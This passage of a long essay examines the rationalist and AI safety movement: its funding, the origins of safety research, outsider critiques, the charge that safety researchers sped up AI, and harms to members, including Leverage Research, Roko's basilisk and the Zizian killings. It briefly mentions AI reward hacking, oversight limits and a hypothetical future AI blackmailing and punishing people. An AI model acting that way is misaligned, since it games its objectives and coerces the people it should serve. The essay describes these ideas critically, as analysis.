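Some people in the movement complain that the field's founders can no longer get grants from its largest funder. Asya's list of her team's biggest grantees is consistent with that. It includes MATS, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, BlueDot (which runs courses) and many university groups, but not MIRI, CFAR or Lightcone. However, the list covers only one team's largest grants, so it doesn't show that anyone is barred from smaller ones. At the end of 2024, MIRI had about two years of reserves and was unsure who would fund it after that (MIRI 2024).

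Such decisions matter more when funding is concentrated. If one organisation pays for the courses, the conferences and much of the research, its staff's opinion of a group can determine whether newcomers ever encounter that group. The survey of what influenced newcomers will then reflect the staff's opinion.

### Which ideas began in the movement

Fear of losing control to machines is much older than LessWrong. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines that became efficient enough might come to dominate people. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion also came decades before the institute.

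The movement helped turn that fear into a research subject. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits Bostrom and Yudkowsky with starting the field by studying very capable AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Bostrom was an Oxford philosopher whose institute had sponsored Overcoming Bias, so even this work came partly from academia. Updateless and functional decision theory came more clearly from rationalists, but few people who train AI systems use them.

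Engineers began to work on safety in larger numbers after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Dario Amodei, its lead author, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The paper replaced the question of how to control a superintelligence with five faults that researchers could study in existing systems:

1. A system may do damage that its goal doesn't mention, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase.
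2. It may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.
3. People may not have time to check everything it does.
4. It may try something dangerous while it is learning.
5. It may fail in conditions unlike those it trained in.

Computer scientists would have run into most of these faults without LessWrong. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also traces the field's history to safety engineering and the ethics of technology, which are unrelated to the movement. But Amodei had discussed AI with Yudkowsky in 2014, and Christiano was one of Amodei's co-authors, so people were already carrying ideas both ways between the movement and computer science.

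Reinforcement learning from human feedback has similarly mixed origins. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Christiano worked on this at OpenAI with Amodei and Geoffrey Irving. They hoped it would be a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't check unaided. Irving suggested having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, while Christiano wanted people to break hard questions into easier ones with the help of AI.

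The movement produced both the theory that AI would advance in a sudden leap and the main argument against it. Christiano made that argument, building partly on Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. He agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would transform the world, but expected it to improve gradually and in public view. Ngo thinks events have supported Christiano's view.

### How outsiders describe the field

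In 2024 the journal *First Monday* published a special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors argued that a few rich industrialists constrain what computer scientists can say in their publications. Two papers in the issue were about the people who worry about AI risk.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) called people in AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They looked at online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a reading group, takes a job at a technology company because of it, and reads the same community's forums after work. Later she realises that this community has influenced most of her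 major decisions, and that governments are now listening to it too.

This description fits the surveys and the three careers well, but it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because a group with close ties can still be right. Agreement within the group is weaker evidence, though, because people who read the same few books and depend on the same few funders did not reach their views independently. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts the warning about a monoculture and proposes rules to counter it, including publishing research materials and disclosing attempts to break a system. Outsiders could then check claims without trusting the people who made them.

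The other paper is harsher. In it, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence has its roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that the discriminatory attitudes of eugenics survive in it. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these are about using technology to enhance or surpass human beings, or about the far future. Gebru and Torres say developers use talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability, and they want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of artificial general intelligence.

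Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes that the label identifies assumptions many people in Silicon Valley share. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to shape humanity's future and think minds descended from ours could spread across the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the label's seven ideas as accepting them all. An effective altruist can fear AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Brennan also thinks the main dispute is about facts. A person who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whether or not she cares about people in the distant future.

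The reply is convincing about individual beliefs, and an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint about accountability, which doesn't depend on whether anyone in the field has read eugenicists. *Whose Safety?* (2026) discusses both *First Monday* papers and points out that AI companies write their own plans for handling catastrophic risk, without public deliberation. The two sides are also closer on policy than their tone suggests. Gebru and Torres's systems for defined tasks resemble Karnofsky's tools, and Torres, like the institute, supports a moratorium on AI research.

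Some journalists who cover AI safety have made the milder criticism that the field is too closed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* discusses its distance from universities, though part of that distance has practical causes. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, which no computer science department can afford, and AI research moves faster than a six-year doctorate. Applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, so plenty of people wanted to join the field. By 2026 it was also taking in more work on governance and AI's effects on society, according to *Studying People to Study AI*.

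### The charge of speeding up AI

The most damaging criticism comes from an insider, Ngo (2026). In *What just happened?*, a sequel to his first post, he argues that people who set out to make AI safe did a great deal to make it powerful. He discusses the three leading companies in turn.

Before co-founding DeepMind, Shane Legg gave talks on the dangers of AI and argued with Yudkowsky in the comments on Overcoming Bias. By 2018 he had started two teams at DeepMind, one that worked on safety and one that tried to build general intelligence. Some of Ngo's friends nicknamed the second one the "danger team".

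At OpenAI, Amodei led the scaling up of the language model GPT-3, arguing partly that safety researchers needed stronger models to study. Christiano and others developed the training from human feedback that later made ChatGPT pleasant to use. Irving then moved to DeepMind, where he helped persuade colleagues to take language models seriously and started work on its first large language model in 2020. Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic, which presented the assistant that became Claude as alignment research.

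According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the same writings about doom inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. The charge that these warnings inspired people to start AI companies is separate from the charge that safety researchers then did work those companies needed. Ngo gives much more evidence for the second, with names, projects and dates.

Ngo is especially critical of the argument from "overhang". According to this argument, if chips get cheaper every year whatever anyone does, but nobody improves the software, AI could leap ahead suddenly when someone does. Improving the software now would use up that potential gradually and give people time to adapt. This works if the supply of chips determines when AI becomes dangerous, because better software then can't bring the date forward. But if software determines the date, a year of extra progress now brings it about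 a year closer. Ngo noticed that researchers used the argument to defend speeding up whichever part of AI they worked on, and rarely checked that some other part would hold progress back. Investment in chips also rose enormously after people saw from ChatGPT what the models could do.

Christiano has defended his own part, saying he thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo answers that in OpenAI's results, people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model more than 100 times its size. That is good evidence that the method helped, but it doesn't show how long a company with no interest in safety would have taken to find it.

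Other readers disputed the charge more broadly. One thought AI was easier to strengthen than to make safe, and that drawing attention to a powerful technology will always inspire some people to race to build it. On that view, the founders may have had no better option, except perhaps silence. Another thought the world was better off with at least one leading company that feared an AI takeover and might support a pause. A third pointed out that Ngo praises research into how intelligence works, which would also speed up AI if it succeeded.

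Nobody can say by how many years the movement sped up or slowed down AI development, and Ngo doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world. He argues that people who bring about the opposite of what they intended shouldn't be trusted with great power until they have openly discussed why. The movement is also less responsible for the acceleration than the AI safety field as a whole. Legg and Christiano took part in the movement's discussions for years, but Ngo describes no such history for Irving. Companies also had commercial reasons to build chatbots, regardless of who invented the methods.

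Still, Yudkowsky had heard the central excuse by 2008, when AI builders told him that if they slowed down, careless rivals would win. Some of his own readers later used the same excuse at the three companies. Their training in reasoning had not stopped them from accepting it, and other forum members didn't always correct them. While writing his history, Ngo reread an old LessWrong post that questioned the community's deference to AI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did this because he feared alienating OpenAI.

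## How the sense of emergency affected members

Someone who thinks AI may soon kill everyone can find it hard to see the point of being a nurse or a novelist. The movement encouraged people to take such conclusions seriously and act on them, and many members lived and worked together. Some former insiders think this combination did serious harm, and some outsiders call the movement a cult.

### From a large goal to a harmful group

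*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan's essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, is the fullest attempt to explain the harm. Brennan, who belongs to the movement, counted perhaps half a dozen small groups in it with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups, and others who remembered the movement's early years. Several were Brennan's friends, former partners or former clients, so they may have spoken more frankly than they would have to a reporter, but the interviewees weren't a random sample.

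Brennan's explanation has roughly four steps:

1. The stakes seem so high that ordinary limits look petty.
2. A newcomer stops trusting conventional experts but doesn't fully trust herself, so she defers to someone who seems to have thought harder.
3. She spends nearly all her time with people who share the same beliefs, so nobody around her objects.
4. She acts on the conclusion of a long argument, even if most people would consider the act wrong.

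To someone who applies expected utility without any other rules, sleep, friendships and promises look trivial beside reducing the risk of extinction. About eight billion people are alive, so cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. But the one in a million is usually a guess, and she may not even know whether her work raises or lowers the danger.

The fourth step is risky because small doubts about each part of a long argument add up. A conclusion that is 60% likely to be true may justify choosing a degree, but not hurting someone.

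Many academics who study cults see beliefs as an excuse for control, and think the control itself works through threats, exhaustion or isolation. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed. They thought the beliefs were the main cause, though isolation had made things worse.

Believing that the stakes are high doesn't by itself ruin people, though. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He used to get out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on it. There he learned to program and became less depressed, and he now works as a programmer and gives to charity. Brennan found that groups did better when they had an outside task, such as learning a skill or building something. The worst groups spent their days on long, tense conversations about their own members' minds.

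### Jessica Taylor and the institute

Jessica Taylor worked as a researcher at the institute from 2015 to 2017 and had severe mental health problems around the end of that time. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she wrote that fear had kept her from saying much about it publicly. She published her account after Zoe Curzi described her own time at Leverage Research, a separate organisation, and another writer said that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented such things.

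In the discussion that followed, Taylor said that in 2017 she had been a "dissident" who fearfully shared criticisms and tried to gather a splinter group. She had noticed people justifying their actions as helpful to the institute. She also doubted that the institute's private research was as good as what it used to publish. Because outsiders couldn't see this research, they couldn't point out its mistakes.

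Other people remembered things differently. One commenter said they had been too willing to defer to Anna Salamon early in their time with CFAR. Another described staff who spent most of their time together and looked down on outsiders. Someone else who had been at CFAR said this didn't match their experience at all, and that their friendships outside the movement had grown stronger while they were there. Someone replying from the institute's side accepted that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered.

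Scott Alexander's reply had the most effect. He attributed Taylor's problems to Michael Vassar, the institute's former president, who had become one of its critics. Alexander wrote that people around Vassar saw normal society as hopelessly corrupt and tried to "jailbreak" each other from it through difficult conversations and, at least sometimes, psychedelic drugs. Taylor answered him in *Occupational Infohazards*. She wrote that her first post had more than 200 karma before his comment and had since fallen to 61, while his comment had reached 382. Yudkowsky was among those who thought she had left out something important.

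Votes don't show what caused an illness, and Alexander was working partly from hearsay. One person he mentioned later corrected a detail about their life but confirmed that they had experienced psychosis. If Alexander was right, Taylor's case is weaker evidence against the institute, but it still fits Brennan's second and third steps. She would have left one circle with unusual beliefs for a smaller one that trusted the outside world even less. Both a stressful job and a harmful group of friends could have contributed.

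### Leverage Research

Leverage fits the explanation better. Its researchers were trying to develop a complete theory of psychology, which they called Connection Theory. They drew charts of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together, and practised "belief reporting", in which someone resolves to tell the truth and then says what she believes. According to Brennan, a person who was briefly irritated with her partner might report that she didn't love him, and leave him because of it.

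When the theory turned out to be incomplete, some researchers moved on to bodywork and other alternative practices. They thought that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and called these processes "demons". The term began as a metaphor, but many came to believe that the occult was a real way to manipulate people's minds. Eventually Leverage split into factions that fought each other with rituals.

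Brennan's interviewees didn't blame a leader. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be losing sleep to panic attacks that her own trainer had caused. Researchers lived together and mostly dated each other, and Leverage handled their meals, transport and post. The research groups kept their work secret from one another, so healthier groups couldn't correct the others. Other rationalists made the isolation worse, because members had to defend Leverage at parties and so went to fewer of them.

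These researchers felt that they were among the most important people who had ever lived, but the main danger they faced day to day came from each other. Leverage is therefore good evidence about the effects of isolation and untested theories, and weaker evidence about the effects of fear of AI. Conditions within Leverage varied a lot. A group that worked on a cryptocurrency stayed fairly normal, while one person in the discussion of Taylor's post thought the psychology team of 2018 and 2019 was the worst part. This person guessed that life on that team would horrify a typical secular American at least ten times more than life at the institute or CFAR.

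### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong member called Roko posted an argument that frightened at least one person at the institute. Some decision theories developed on LessWrong let two agents cooperate without communicating, if each knows how the other decides. Roko pointed out that the agents might live at different times. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains that the later agent can seemingly blackmail the earlier one before the later one exists. Roko suggested that a future AI with otherwise good goals might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to build it. He meant this as an objection to Yudkowsky's proposal for what an ideal AI should want.

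To see what Bob gains, suppose his threat raises the chance that Alice helps by d, her help is worth G to him, and punishing her costs him k. If she helps with probability h once he has made the threat, then:

EU(threaten) − EU(don't threaten) = d × G − (1 − h) × k

If Alice ignores threats, d is zero, and Bob only loses by being the kind of agent that makes them. Also, unlike Alice, real people can't read the code of an AI that nobody has built. They can imagine one that punishes and one that doesn't, but their fear won't depend on which kind the real AI is. Once it exists, it therefore has no reason to punish them.

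The theories allow agents to make threats and promises across time. But, as *Roko's basilisk* notes, this doesn't imply that someone can successfully blackmail an agent who follows them, and a threat would need far more shared information and trust than people have with a future AI. Another wiki's article on *Roko's basilisk* reports that Yudkowsky has said his decision theories tell rational agents to ignore blackmail. However, nobody has worked out in general what depends on an agent's decision procedure, so no proof rules out every variant.

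Yudkowsky at first responded furiously. He told Roko, in a comment quoted in IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk*, that only thinking about a superintelligence's blackmail in enough detail could give it a motive to follow through. He removed the post and banned the subject for about five years because he worried that people would be distressed and that some version of the argument might work. He later called the removal "a huge mistake". Outside websites discussed the banned idea, and *Roko’s basilisk* records that many of them assumed he had banned it because LessWrong's users believed it. Rob Bensinger replied in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015) that the users generally didn't believe it.

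So the episode is poor evidence that the movement believed in the basilisk, but it shows that an abstract argument with no visible danger could give nightmares to someone in a small, serious group. The argument may have affected others later. Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer who came to the Bay Area hoping to join the movement, wrote on her blog that she had come to expect hostile AIs to torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

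### The Zizians

Journalists and prosecutors use the name "Zizians", which comes from LaSota, for a small circle of vegans and anarchists, many of whom came from the rationalist community. Its members reject the name. They believed that the two halves of a person's brain can have different values, and that one half can sleep while the other stays awake. LaSota attended CFAR events until staff raised concerns about her and stopped inviting her. In 2019 she and three others protested in robes and masks at a CFAR retreat, and police arrested them.

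Six people have died in events that the authorities connect with the group. Two of the dead belonged to it.

| Event | Deaths | Allegation | State of the case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallejo, California, November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, an associate | Several people attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot her while defending himself | Two alleged attackers face murder charges over her death, with a trial due in January 2027 |
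| Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle took part in killing them, and did not act alone | Prosecutors charged her in June. She denies involvement |
| Vallejo, 17 January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder killed him to stop him from testifying about the first attack | Snyder faces a murder charge |
| Coventry, Vermont, 20 January 2025 | David Maland, a border agent, and Bauckholt, an associate | Teresa Youngblut opened fire during a traffic stop | Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty |

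None of these cases had reached a verdict by mid-November 2026. VTDigger's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026) reported that September's hearing in the Vermont case was the first in just over a year, and that the two sides were still exchanging evidence. Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account. Elder-Connors's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) reported their claim that agents tried to detain the pair for smuggling migrants despite knowing that Bauckholt, a German citizen, had a valid visa. A week later, Keays's *‘Substantial concerns’* (2026) reported that the defence was questioning whether the officers' accounts were accurate and candid.

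Authorities call LaSota the leader but have not charged her with any of the killings. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that she was charged in Pennsylvania with obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths. She also faces state charges in Maryland of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs, and a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive. Her lawyers say she denies that she and her friends formed a cult. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that she would represent herself in the federal case.

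### Always escalating

Brennan thinks the violence came directly from a version of decision theory in which people should always escalate when threatened. The Zizians had argued seriously for this theory for years. Snyder apparently had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so group pressure is a poor explanation for what he allegedly did.

But Brennan also says any account of the group's inner life is speculative, because it has no former members to interview. No court has yet decided what happened or why. Prosecutors say Lind was killed to silence a witness, a motive unrelated to decision theory, and he had earlier sued members of the group for unpaid rent. People who already want to fight may also be drawn to a theory that supports fighting.

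The formal theories don't support the rule. A follower of functional decision theory may refuse to pay an accurate blackmailer, because refusing makes the blackmail less likely in the first place. Refusing is different from attacking him, and it pays only if it prevents enough threats. Suppose giving in costs c each time and a fight costs F, and that a person who gives in receives n threats while one who escalates receives m:

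Cost of giving in = n × c

Cost of escalating = m × F

If a rent dispute is worth $10,000 and a potentially deadly fight costs the equivalent of $10 million, escalating is better only if it scares off more than 999 threats in every 1,000. A police officer usually stops a car without knowing how the driver responds to threats. In that case, escalating scares off no threats and costs a thousand times as much as giving in. The theories also take an agent's goals as given, so she can't use them to work out how much another person's life is worth.

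Still, the gap in functional decision theory allows misuse. Someone who wants to believe that landlords and police are responding to her policy can assume they are, and there is no agreed method for showing her she is wrong.

### How common is the harm?

Defenders of the movement point out that these cases involve a few people among thousands. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking guessed that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start calling a group "cult-y" when it has three or four. The rationalists have strong beliefs that most of society doesn't share, and a founder whom many admire. But Yudkowsky has mostly kept out of running the community, and Brennan notes that he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. LessWrong also published Karnofsky's attack on the institute. The word "cult" fits parts of Leverage much better than the movement as a whole.

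Another defence is that members of the harmful groups might have had breakdowns anywhere. Many were mentally ill, traumatised or short of money, and a disproportionate number were transgender people whose families had often cut them off. This makes it harder to blame the movement's ideas, but it also means that organisers could expect vulnerable newcomers. Brennan thinks the Sequences attract such people by seeming to offer an art of thinking that will solve their problems and let them help decide humanity's future.

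The Zizians had also broken with the movement, and regarded CFAR and the institute as corrupt. CFAR had shut LaSota out years before the deaths, and a rationalist had published a warning about her group. But Salamon had wanted to keep LaSota out of one programme even earlier, and a committee had overruled her.

Case reports can't show whether rationalists come to harm more often than similar people do. If one adult in 4,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, a community of 4,000 would have about ten in a decade even if belonging to it had no effect on their risk. Nobody knows how many people belong to the movement, and nobody has a full list of breakdowns. The defendants in the four Zizian murder cases appear to be connected, so the cases are closer to one event than to four separate ones. Observing one such group is statistically compatible with an expected number anywhere from 0.03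 to 5.6 over the same period.

The same problem affects Brennan's four steps. Even if every harmful group went through them, the risk to a new group depends on how many other groups did so safely. If six out of 12 groups that went through the steps became harmful, the risk is 50%, but if it was six out of 600, the risk is 1%. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just more interesting to read about.

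Much of Brennan's advice would be sensible at either rate, such as keeping work, housing and therapy separate and having some friends outside the movement. Brennan also suggests that rationalists talk more about acts that nobody should commit, however good the argument for them seems, and stop treating people who can't get a job in AI safety as if their lives were pointless.
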